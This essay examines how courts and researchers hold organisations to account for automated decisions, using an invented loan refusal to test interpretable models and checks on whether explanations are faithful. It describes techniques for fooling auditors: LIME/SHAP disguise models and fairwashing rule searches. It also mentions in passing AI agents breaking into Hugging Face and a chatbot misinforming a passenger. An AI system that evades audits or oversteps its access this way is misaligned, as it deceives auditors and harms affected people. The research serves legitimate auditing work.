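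An environmental group objected to several permits. The court warned that if opponents can't see what a partly automated decision is based on, they can't contest it on equal terms. It held that the responsible ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the system in full, in good time and without being asked. Opponents could then examine these themselves or hire an expert, and judges could check whether the decision was lawful.

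The court found two gaps that nobody could have discovered by rerunning AERIUS, because the same inputs would have given the same answer every time. The government expected average nitrogen deposition to fall from 1,830 mol per hectare in 2012 to 1,515 in 2030 even without new measures, but ammonia concentrations in the air had stopped falling around 2000. The authorities said they had allowed for this, but nothing in the documents explained how. The government also claimed a safety margin because it had assumed economic growth of 2.5% a year. It hadn't said how much growth it expected, so nobody could tell how large the margin was.

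The court gave the ministers a chance to fill the gaps and referred questions about the national assessment to the EU's highest court. In 2019, it held that the assessment couldn't support the permits.

De Poorter and Goossens argue in *Effectieve rechtsbescherming bij algoritmische besluitvorming in het bestuursrecht* that courts need to examine the substance of algorithmic administrative decisions because officials have less control over them and play a smaller part in making them. In the nitrogen ruling, for example, the judges tested the forecasts as well as the paperwork.

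Italy's Council of State made a broader demand in April 2019. The education ministry had used software to assign newly hired teachers to schools. Some ended up in distant provinces or in types of school they hadn't chosen, and nobody could explain to them how the software had matched people to posts. The court treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written in mathematical form, so people must be able to know who wrote it, how they developed it, how it reaches a decision, which priorities it applies and what data it uses. Judges must be able to review all of this. The assignments were impossible to understand, and the court held that this was enough to make the procedure unlawful.

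In December 2019, the same court added that a software company's wish for confidentiality is no excuse, and that a person must be able to check an automated decision and confirm or reject it.

This "knowability" requirement suits software that follows written rules. The ministry could at least have handed over the ranking rules. The bank's language model has no written rule for turning a credit file into 54, so a strict court might conclude that a public body can't use such a model for such decisions. A more lenient court might accept a description of the instructions, the data and the test results. The Italian rulings don't clearly settle which approach is right.

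### A bank deposit counted as income

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to people with no income and no other grant. From 2022, people could apply only online. The system checked their bank accounts and government databases, and officials often treated its decision as final. According to the legal scholar Gaffley, the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government estimated that 18.3 million people were in the target group.

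The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court, and in January 2025 the High Court declared several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The court considered whether the process respected people's rights to social security and equality, and found that it did not. No one had to analyse a complicated model to find out why. The system could count any deposit as income, even a short-term loan or money that someone was holding for a relative. Its databases were also out of date, so it probably recorded some unemployed people as having jobs.

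The government appealed the ruling. The Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the case when Gaffley wrote, so the ruling may not be final.

A replay would have confirmed each of these refusals, and a counterfactual would have shown a rejected applicant that she would have qualified without the deposit. Both would have been accurate, but she needed a court that could decide whether a deposit was a lawful reason to refuse her.

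### Someone who can answer for it

Courts also want a person or organisation to take responsibility for the output. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot, which had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after booking. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements.

The software company Workday takes the opposite position in a case about AI hiring tools, saying that its tools merely assess qualifications and that employers make the decisions. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and received only rejections (Montgomery, 2026, *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*). On 22 June 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco let his class action proceed. Workday must now answer claims that its tools violated California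 civil-rights law and federal disability law, partly by screening people out for signs of disability, such as gaps in work history.

The judge hasn't decided whether the tools discriminated, and the ruling doesn't establish what Workday has to explain. But under the ruling, a supplier can't get such a case dismissed at the outset by arguing that its customers are responsible.

Montgomery objects that a human reviewer typically sees a recommendation without the reasoning behind it, and that the record then lists the approval as a human decision. An employer could therefore name a responsible person who doesn't know why the software rejected anyone. Houston's school district similarly acted on scores it couldn't check.

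### Reasons made up for the court

Courts distrust reasons that appear only after someone sues. The leading American case is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation. The Commission based its order on earlier court rulings about trustees. The Supreme Court thought those rulings didn't support the order and refused to uphold it on grounds the Commission hadn't relied on. The Commission then reconsidered, reached the same result for different reasons, and won when the case returned in 1947. So an agency can't defend an old decision with new reasons, though it may make a new decision based on them.

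English courts apply a similar rule. In *Ermakov* (1996), Westminster council had refused to house a family because it wasn't satisfied that they had suffered harassment in Greece. Once the case reached court, an official said he would have refused them even if the harassment had been real, because they could have stayed in Greece. The Court of Appeal wouldn't accept this. Evidence given later may clarify the original reasons, but it normally can't replace them. Without such a rule, a public body could wait to see which of its reasons failed and then produce another.

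*Loomis* is hard to reconcile with this. At a later hearing, the sentencing judge said that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the COMPAS scores. Nobody could test that claim, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted it, noting that at the original sentencing he had also cited the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. He had, but he had listed the risk scores alongside them as a reason for ruling out probation.

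The bank can rerun its model, and its later tests point to the missed payments. However, the only reason written down on the day was in the model's output, which cited the applicant's eleven months in the job. A judge who preferred that account just because it was older would pick the wrong one.

It is better to treat the tests as evidence about the old decision than as a new reason for it. They are useful because they run on the original file and model, which the bank must have preserved before it knew what it wanted to prove. If the bank instead searched its lending policy for another ground that would have justified a refusal, it would be doing what the courts in *Chenery* and *Ermakov* refused to allow. Those rulings bind public bodies, but a judge in a private dispute would also have good reason to be suspicious.

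### What a deceived system relied on

Sometimes the organisation that runs the system says it is the victim. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), a law firm's summary of a 2025 English judgment, describes how traders submitted 4,170 refund claims for Danish dividend tax between 2012 and 2015. The Danish tax authority, SKAT, paid about £1.4 billion and then sued for fraud in *SKAT v Solo Capital*.

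To win, SKAT had to prove that it had relied on false statements in the claims. The employee who processed them didn't have to assess whether the statements were true, so SKAT couldn't show that a person had relied on them. English law also recognises "systemic reliance", where a computer system relies on a statement that nobody reads. The claimant has to show that the designers built the system on the basis that whoever submits the information is vouching for it. SKAT produced no evidence of such a design, so the traders had exploited its system without deceiving it. The system paid any claim submitted in the correct form, and the judge called its controls "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent".

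The Court of Appeal will hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027. If the judgment stands, companies will have to be able to prove what their automated systems were supposed to depend on.

A bank that had lent to someone with an invented income could face the same question. Its design documents might show that the bank asked for income to judge whether people could repay, but not that the language model had used the figure. The bank could rerun the application with the true income and see whether the score still passed. SKAT's system was much simpler, so the judgment doesn't settle whether a court would require that test.

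### Machine output as evidence

The bank might also want to use the score itself as evidence, for example to prove that the applicant was a bad risk. In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to be useful, draw on sufficient facts and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. A party might avoid these requirements by presenting a program's output without calling an expert.

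Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if that rule would have applied to the same evidence from a witness. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The rule would need the approval of the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and on the usual timetable it couldn't take effect before December 2027.

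The rule would apply to explanations as well as scores. If the bank offered a program's report that the missed payments accounted for most of the refusal, the judge would have to ask whether the program's method was reliable and had worked properly on this file. A general account of how the program works wouldn't be enough.

But the rule would cover only evidence in court. It wouldn't stop a bank from using an unreliable model to refuse loans, and it wouldn't have helped Loomis even if Wisconsin had adopted it. When he argued that COMPAS would fail the test for expert evidence, the court replied that the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing.

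### The bank before a judge

In these cases, courts repeatedly ask whether the affected person could see the basis of the decision, whether anyone could recompute it, who can answer for it, and whether the reasons given date from when it was made. No court applies all these tests in every case, but a cautious bank would prepare for them all.

The bank could disclose the credit file, its instructions to the model and the cut-off. If it rents the model, it can't disclose the weights. It could avoid Houston's trouble by letting the applicant's expert submit altered files to the same model. With only that access, though, the expert would still have to take the provider's word for which model was running.

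Recomputing the score is harder because the bank's score can change by several points between runs, and the Texas court worried about hundredths of a point. A judge could reasonably ask why a refusal should depend on a random draw, and the bank would need a manager who can give a better reason for that choice than that the supplier set it up that way.

### A lawful process with an unexplained result

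Critics object that courts too often accept a description of the process when nobody can explain the particular result. Loomis learned what information went into COMPAS and received warnings about it, but he never learned why he scored as a high risk. A bank could likewise produce its purchasing records, test results and audit reports, show that it used the right credit file, and still not know why the model gave this applicant a score of 54.

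Defenders of reviewability reply that the refusal was lawful if the bank had the right facts, used only lawful factors and applied the rules it had announced, however the system produced the score from the file. They say it isn't a court's job to reconstruct anyone's reasoning. They can add that courts don't always accept a general description. The Texas court found one inadequate because the teachers couldn't use it to detect an error in their own scores.

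This is a good reply when the complaint concerns the wrong file, an unauthorised change to the system or a rule that was unlawful from the start, as in South Africa. It is much weaker when the decision's legality depends on what influenced the score. If the applicant claims that the model gave her a lower score because of her ethnic origin, the bank can't show that only lawful factors were used by describing how it bought and tested the system. It would have to test whether her origin affected the score. A court that accepted the bank's procedures instead of that test would be assuming that her origin had no effect, which is the point in dispute.

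## A readable model or proven reliability instead of an explanation

So far, every way of answering the applicant has required someone to work out after the refusal what an opaque model did with her file. Some statisticians and philosophers think the bank should have avoided that task, either by scoring applicants with a model simple enough to read or by using any model that had passed good enough tests, readable or not. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote calls these positions interpretability by design and reliabilism, and treats both as rivals to explainable AI.

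### The dilemma for a separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) objects to the common practice of training a simpler model to imitate an opaque one and then presenting the imitation as an explanation of the original. Rudin argues that if the imitation always agreed with the original, a bank could simply use the imitation instead. But if it agrees only 90% of the time, it is wrong about one applicant in ten, and nobody knows which ones.

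Matching results aren't enough either, because two models can reach them from different factors. Rudin's example is a program that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation could make nearly the same predictions from race. A judge who read the imitation would believe that the program used race when it didn't.

This argument works against explanations that stand in for a whole model, but not against a single tested fact, such as the effect of the man's sex on the Finnish lender's decision. Rudin separately objects that the smallest change in such counterfactuals may differ from person to person, and that counterfactuals don't help anyone combine the model's result with information outside the database. Both are fair complaints about the usefulness of counterfactuals, but neither makes a counterfactual false.

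### A scorecard for the loan

Rudin would have the bank use something like the following scorecard, which is invented. The cut-off is still 60.

| Item | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points for everyone | 50 | 50 |
| Steady income for two years | +20 | +20 |
| Less than a year in the present job | −4 | −4 |
| Each missed card payment in the past two years | −4 | −12 |
| Total | | 54 |

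The applicant scored 54, 6 points short of the cutoff of 60. Her missed payments took 12 points off her score and her short time in the job took off 4. With ten years in the job she would have scored 58 and still been refused, but without the missed payments she would have scored 66. If the missed payments were another woman's, she can cross out that line and redo the sum herself. The scoring isn't random, so the same file always gives 54, and an auditor can check it eighteen months later with only the scorecard and the file.

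The card wouldn't have stopped the credit bureau from mixing up the files, and it doesn't show why a missed payment should take off 4 points rather than 2. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, give a similar readable model, in which recent defaults have a weight of 0.5 and income −0.2. They argue that people will accept a decision only if they also think it is justified, and a list of weights doesn't justify a decision.

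People wrote such cards by hand long before machine learning. Rudin wants programs to find them in data, by looking for the model that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of past cases the model gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if that rule corrects the predictions for at least 1% of the past cases. The search is hard because there are so many possible combinations of rules, but a program called CORELS finished it in under a minute on records from Broward County, Florida. Its rules predicted an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. They predicted no arrest for everyone else.

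Rudin reports that these three rules were about as accurate on the same records as COMPAS, which is the secret program in the *Loomis* case and uses more than 130 factors. Anyone can read the rules, unlike COMPAS, and see that they use sex only for people aged 18 to 20, which a defendant could object to.

A short card also gives clerks fewer chances to make typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 4% of forms with four entries.

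*No silver bullet* (2023) argues that readable models have no rigorous definition and that even they need explaining. Suppose the bank used a decision tree that asked first how long the applicant had been in her job and then how many payments she had missed. Her path through it would read "less than a year in the job, three missed payments, refuse". But if the tree also refuses people with three missed payments who have been in their jobs for decades, her short time in the job made no difference, even though it is on the path. Someone has to compare the branches to find that out. With five questions, this takes a minute and the answer is certain. With 200, it might take a program, and the tree would no longer be readable in practice.

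### Whether readable models lose accuracy

Rudin argues that, contrary to a common assumption, a bank can use a readable model without making more bad decisions when its data is structured, meaning tables whose columns have an obvious meaning, such as income or number of missed payments. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that the readable and opaque models performed equally well.

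Readable models can also help people correct the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' results differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the records and correcting them.

Rudin attributes such results to the fact that many different models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. This should also worry the bank, because if another equally accurate model would have approved the applicant, it is hard to say that her file required a refusal.

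More recent evidence is mixed. In "Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off" (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tables of data. An additive model works like a scorecard but can use a curve for each factor instead of fixed points. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But in the same year, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that their TabPFN, a large neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, beat the earlier methods they tested by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Nobody can read TabPFN the way they can read a scorecard, so a readable model that was as accurate as unreadable ones in 2018 may not match them now.

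The bank would have to measure the difference on its own loans. Half a percentage point amounts to 500 decisions in 100,000 applications. Rudin suggests that lawmakers could ban opaque models for some important decisions wherever a readable one performs as well. A weaker proposal would only require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. That rule seems easy to defend, since a bank that has never tried a scorecard can't claim it needs a language model.

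Readable models are harder to build for text. In "Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models" (2025), Chung-En Sun and colleagues made a language model sort texts by scoring them on named concepts and then combining the scores in a simple sum. Its accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary models. The sum is readable, but a neural network still produces the concept scores.

In "Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits" (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to understand by training small language models in which most weights were zero, so that each artificial neuron had only a few connections. The models became easier to understand but less capable, so the trade-off that Rudin calls a myth has so far been real for language models. Larger models eased the trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them understandable beyond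 tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny for a language model.

### Where only a language model can do the task

Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had yet to find an important decision that needed a fully opaque model. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, replies that in many fields a readable model is no longer an option, because "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli proposes having a language model extract facts from documents and a Bayesian network draw the conclusion. A Bayesian network is a diagram of named conditions, with arrows between those that depend on each other and a table of probabilities for each condition.

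Leonelli's example is a claim for a state benefit. The language model reads the file and reports that the claimant is unemployed but that it is unclear whether she has a regular income. The network flags the two reports as inconsistent, so the software has the language model search the file again for evidence of income, such as bank statements. The second reading finds no regular income, and the network gives a probability of 0.87 that she is eligible. A claimant who disagrees can point to the condition that is wrong, such as her record of contributions.

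The network should treat the language model's report as evidence of limited strength, as Leonelli would, rather than as fact. Suppose that only 10% of applicants with a steady income have missed three payments, and the language model reports from a badly scanned letter that this applicant has. If such a report is nine times as likely when the payments were missed as when they weren't, the odds that this applicant missed them rise from 1:9 to 9:9, which is a probability of 50%. If the network took the report as fact, the probability would rise to 100%.

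Leonelli acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to get a trustworthy "nine times" out of a language model. The benefit claim is a worked illustration, not an experiment. If the language model regularly overlooks the wording that matters, the network will apply correct rules to wrong facts, and the tidy result may impress officials more than the language model's answer alone would have. A benefits office would also have to decide what to do with 0.87, since a claimant normally either meets the legal conditions or doesn't.

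The bank's problem is easier. The credit file already lists missed payments as data, so ordinary software can count them. A language model would be useful only for something like a letter from the applicant explaining that she was in hospital when she missed the payments. The model could turn the letter into another line on the scorecard, "in hospital at the time: yes". Nobody would know how the model had read the letter, but the applicant could check the line against what she wrote, which she can't do with a score of 54.

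Dividing the work doesn't help much when the output is a long text or a series of actions. No scorecard could have chosen the commands that OpenAI's agents used to break into Hugging Face, so investigators would still have had to reconstruct why the agents chose them.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London thinks the demand for readable models can do harm, at least in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies patients' moods. They were justified in using both drugs because they had evidence that the drugs helped.

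Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this plausible theory was false. London concludes that when doctors have incomplete knowledge of causes, they should trust careful tests over a plausible explanation, and that preferring a less accurate model because it is simpler can lead to deaths. *“Just” accuracy?*, a paper on allocating medical resources, also interprets him as valuing proven accuracy above all.

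London would require more than an impressive score before a hospital used a model. He would restrict each system to the exact task it was tested on, try it on patients from different places, compare it with current practice in trials, and keep checking it afterwards.

London's disagreement with supporters of readable models is clearest in a case described by Rich Caruana and colleagues. A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. A doctor who used the rating to decide whom to send home could have killed someone. Caruana's team preferred a readable model because they could see and correct its weight for asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under existing care, and that the error would be using its predictions to decide who needed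 care. Both are right, but this kind of misuse is much easier to notice with a readable model.

Different incentives also weaken the comparison between medicine and lending. A doctor and a patient both want the treatment to work, while a bank can profit from a system that treats some applicants badly. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI allocates medical resources. Like a refused borrower, a patient who loses a hospital bed to someone else has reason to ask for more than the system's success rate.

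### What people want an explanation for

In "Against Interpretability" (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that people usually want to interpret a model for a further purpose, such as justifying its decisions or preventing discrimination. She thinks that treating interpretability as the problem hides other ways to achieve those aims. For example, a regulator who suspects the bank of discrimination could compare its decisions on similar applicants from different groups without interpreting the model. Krishnan also doubts that "interpretable" has a precise meaning when applied to algorithms.

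According to Brandes, Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue that explaining an algorithmic decision isn't enough to make it legitimate, and that people must above all be able to justify and contest it. On this view, even a perfectly explained loan refusal could be illegitimate if the bank can't justify it under its lending policy or the law.

Muralidharan and Savulescu similarly argue that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on seeing how an algorithm works than on understanding why its decision is correct. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) say in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people who want to contest a decision need to know its rationale as well as how the system works.

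This works well for checking whether the bank should have refused the applicant, but less well for detecting discrimination in a single case. If the model marked her down for her ethnic origin, the bank might still find a sound reason in its lending policy for refusing her, and she would never learn what had happened. Krishnan's group comparison could reveal a pattern of discrimination, but it couldn't show that the applicant was one of the people harmed.

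### Right 98 times in 100

If the bank tells the applicant that its system is right 98 times in 100, she still doesn't know whether its decision about her was one of the errors. The chance that it was isn't necessarily 2%.

Suppose the system gets 20 of 1,000 applications wrong, and all 20 are refusals of people who would have repaid. If the bank refused 120 people altogether, one refusal in six was wrong. The rate may be even higher among people who complain, because some of them know something the bank doesn't, such as that the missed payments aren't theirs.

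The bank may not be able to measure how many of its refusals were wrong, because it finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. In a drug trial, by contrast, researchers follow both the patients who took the drug and those who didn't. The bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, or rely on estimates.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes two ways a decision can be wrong. It can misjudge the actual outcome, or it can misjudge what the person's data warrant. The applicant might have repaid even though refusing her was reasonable given her file, or her file might not have supported a refusal in the first place. The paper finds that explanations, even combined with human intuition, establish neither kind of error. At most they show that the model misjudges some similar case or is inaccurate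 on cases close to hers, which gives her weaker grounds for overturning the refusal. Other evidence can give her stronger grounds, such as evidence that equally accurate models give different results for her.

So an explanation of the score wouldn't necessarily settle her complaint either, but the bank could still give her something more useful than its average. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked, and notes that this information need not be an explanation. It could be a measure of how uncertain the model was about her case. In the bank's tests, 20 of 100 runs on her original file reached the cut-off, so she could fairly argue that a person should look at a case this close.

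### Deciding the case again

Defenders of reliability can do better than cite the model's average performance. They can propose that a loan officer decide the case again if the applicant thinks the bank got it wrong. The officer obtains the correct credit file, applies the lending policy and decides without seeing the old score. If the missed payments aren't hers, she gets the loan, and nobody has to find out how the model reached a score of 54.

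Rerunning the model isn't the same thing. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws on administrative law, says designers should consider whether a review by algorithm would simply produce the same decision. The bank's model might produce a different one, but only by luck, since a rerun on an unchanged file would give the applicant a 20% chance of approval.

A real second decision needs a standard that exists apart from the model. The loan officer has one if the lending policy sets a limit on missed payments. If the policy is only "refuse anyone who scores below 60", the officer has nothing to apply except the score. South Africa's grant for people without an income is an easier case, because an official can check whether a bank deposit was a loan from a relative. A prediction that someone will commit a crime is much harder to review, because no file contains the right answer.

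The facts must also still be available. A credit bureau can usually correct a mixed-up file after eighteen months, but a bank that judged applicants partly on a recorded interview needs to have kept the recording. And the person who decides again must be free to disagree. An officer who sees the 54 first, or who has three minutes per case, will probably confirm it.

Even a correct second decision may come too late. A bank can still lend to an applicant it wrongly rejected, but perhaps not in time for her to buy the house she wanted. An employer can't easily give a rejected candidate a job that someone else has held for a year, and nobody can give back the time a defendant has spent in prison.

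Deciding the case again also corrects errors only for people who complain. If the agent searches for credit files by name alone, it will keep fetching the wrong ones, and most of the people affected will never know they had grounds to object. To fix the search, the bank needs to find out how the first refusal arose, even if this applicant no longer needs to know.

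## Whether a true account can be told from a false one

The bank in the loan example has two accounts of its refusal, one citing the applicant's eleven months in her job and the other her missed payments. Both sound reasonable, and an applicant who received only the first could not tell that it was misleading.

Requiring lenders to explain their decisions, and penalising bad explanations, makes sense if experts can detect false accounts. If they can't, the requirement mainly rewards lenders for writing convincing letters, and the applicant would be better off with a complete record, a scorecard she can add up herself, or independent tests of how the model treats people.

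Reading an explanation isn't enough to judge its faithfulness, so Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to measure faithfulness in degrees rather than treat it as all or nothing. Researchers test it by removing the factor an explanation cites, scrambling the model, or planting a known cause.

### Removing the cited factor

If the missed payments lowered the score, deleting them should raise it. The bank tested this by rerunning the application without them. Researchers use two standard metrics based on the same idea. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes without the factors an explanation cites, and sufficiency measures how little it changes when only those factors remain.

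Deleting one input at a time to see whether the output changes can miss a real cause. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has either three missed payments or a large overdraft, and an applicant has both. Deleting either one alone doesn't change the outcome, so a bank using this test would conclude that neither mattered.

It can also indicate a cause that isn't there. If the bank blanks out the whole payment history, the file is unlike those the model normally receives, and the score may change because of the blank itself. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model without the factor, which avoids such unusual files, but the retrained model isn't the one that refused the applicant.

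In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) cites two further problems. Jennifer Hsia and colleagues showed that comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can rise without any change in the predictions or the explanations. Joseph Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness score of a circuit, the part of a network that supposedly carries out a task, depends heavily on seemingly minor choices about how to switch parts off.

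### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model changes. For the model f(x) = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, an explanation based on sensitivity consists of the weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>, so changing the weights must change the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues applied this test to saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's output. They replaced the weights of trained models with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. In another version, they trained a model on images with shuffled labels, so there was no real relationship between images and labels to learn.

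*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that the maps produced by two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, didn't depend on the model's weights or its training data, although both methods had done well on other measures.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found a similar problem with data in tables. They trained a model to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of model on random labels. The SHAP explanations for the two models were hard to tell apart.

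Passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on the model in some way. A method that always picked the wrong factor would pass, as long as it picked a different wrong factor when the weights changed. Failing the test isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images, and that Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks designed to avoid this problem.

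### Planting a known cause

For those tasks, the researchers used images that contained several objects, such as a digit and a shape. They trained one model to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape, so they knew which object determined each result. The maps highlighted the object that each model had been trained to recognise.

The hints that researchers add to exam questions are planted causes too, and so were the steps in Mahale's four-step chain.

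This is the best of the three tests because it has a correct answer, but planted causes are simpler than most real ones. The output of a model trained to recognise one shape has one clear cause, while a loan score may depend on dozens of details that affect each other. As with the hints, finding the planted cause doesn't show that the rest of an explanation is right.

### A biased model with harmless explanations

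*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company that wants to hide discrimination can design its model to defeat these methods. Both methods explain a result by altering the input many times and observing the outputs. LIME then fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around that one case.

Slack and colleagues noticed that the altered cases that LIME and SHAP use often look unlike real people, and trained a detector to tell them apart. Their system sent real cases to a biased model that decided only by race or sex, and altered cases to a harmless model that used something else, such as the loan rate as a share of income. LIME and SHAP therefore mostly measured the harmless model, even though the biased one made the decisions about real people.

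The table shows how often this moved race or sex out of first place in the explanation. The last column shows how often the system built to fool SHAP still made the same decision as the biased model.

| Cases | Only factor in the biased model | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 US communities | Racial makeup | 100% | 100% | 75% |
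| 1,000 German borrowers | Sex | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The system built to fool LIME matched the biased model every time. SHAP was harder to fool, especially when the harmless model used two factors instead of one. The success rates then fell to 67% for the defendants and 71% for the communities. A disguise built for LIME didn't work against SHAP at all, so an auditor has some advantage if the company doesn't know which method the auditor will use.

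Despite the disguise, anyone who compared the system's real decisions would have noticed the bias, because the version built for LIME rated every Black defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk. The bank's test of the missed payments would be harder to fool than LIME, because a file without three missed payments looks like an ordinary applicant's.

### Fairwashing

A company can also leave its biased model alone and search for an explanation that makes it look fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program that does this. It builds on CORELS, the rule-finding program that Rudin used, and looks for the list of rules that makes this sum as small as possible:

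(1 − β) × share of the model's decisions the rules get wrong + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness here is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable results. When β is zero, the program selects an imitation of the model only for being short and accurate. As β rises, it gives more weight to keeping that gap small.

One model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and its results for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. The program found rules that matched the model's predictions for 90.8% of people but had a gap of 5.8 points. Sex was the second most important factor in the model and the least important in the rules. For a model that predicted reoffending, the gap between Black and white defendants was 17 points in the model and 8 in the rules, but the rules matched only 74.8% of the model's decisions.

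Explaining one person's result is easier still, because the rules have to match the model only on that person. The program produced a perfectly fair explanation for each of 2,634 women whom the first model had put in the lower income group. A woman who complained could have received rules that gave her actual result and treated men and women alike, even though the model treated them differently.

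An auditor can't reliably detect fairwashing from a drop in an explanation's accuracy. Aïvodji and colleagues noticed that explanations for whole groups fitted new people slightly less well. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this on four datasets and four types of model. They found explanations that were less than half as unfair as the models but still matched at least 81% of the models' decisions on the reoffending data and at least 90% on the other three datasets. These explanations worked about as well on new people, and even on other models.

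Aïvodji and colleagues suggest that the auditor instead work out the range of unfairness across all the accurate imitations. If they range from very fair to very unfair, a fair one produced by the company is hardly evidence that the original is fair.

### When the bank chooses its own explanation

Bordt and colleagues argue that companies don't need such tricks. They distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the best explanation, from adversarial ones, where the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests. For example, an engineer fixing a model wants to know what is wrong with it, while a bank that has refused a loan wants an explanation that the applicant can't use against it.

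The bank can choose the method, its settings, the people it compares her with and, before any of that, which of several equally accurate models to use. In data on German borrowers with 20 factors each, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every person. Fewer than half of the explanations that worked for one type of model also worked for another type that had given the same decision. They conclude that there is no single true reason for a complicated model's decision, and that an outsider has no principled basis for objecting to the bank's choice.

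They also think an examiner gains little from checking the bank's explanation. To check it, she has to be able to submit cases to the model, and then she can look for discrimination directly. Günther and colleagues also cite a proof by Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg (2024) that an auditor who can query both decisions and explanations may need an enormous number of queries to check the explanations after the fact if each person's file has many factors.

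The argument about incentives is convincing. The claim that there is no true reason needs more care, because each of the 100 counterfactuals for a German borrower correctly describes a change that would have reversed the decision. The bank can mislead her by choosing among them, as the Finnish lender could have done, but it can't change which counterfactuals are true. If the applicant's own expert chooses what to test, for example by running the model without the missed payments, the bank doesn't select the answer.

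Bordt and colleagues would probably accept this, since they say that what matters is that the examiner designs the test. But they go too far in calling the bank's explanation useless once the examiner can run tests. An examiner with a few hours and a long credit file needs to know where to start, and the bank's written reasons give her a claim to try to disprove.

For cases where nobody should have such discretion, they propose banning opaque models and using readable ones instead. They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research on whether a company with something to hide could manipulate those too.

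### How often careful methods disagree

Even people with no reason to cheat get conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the explanations conflict. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

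Krishna and colleagues used the interviews to develop ways to measure disagreement, such as the share of the most important factors that two explanations have in common. If each explanation lists five factors and three are on both lists, agreement is 0.6. They also checked whether the factors were in the same order and pushed the result in the same direction. They compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across different types of model.

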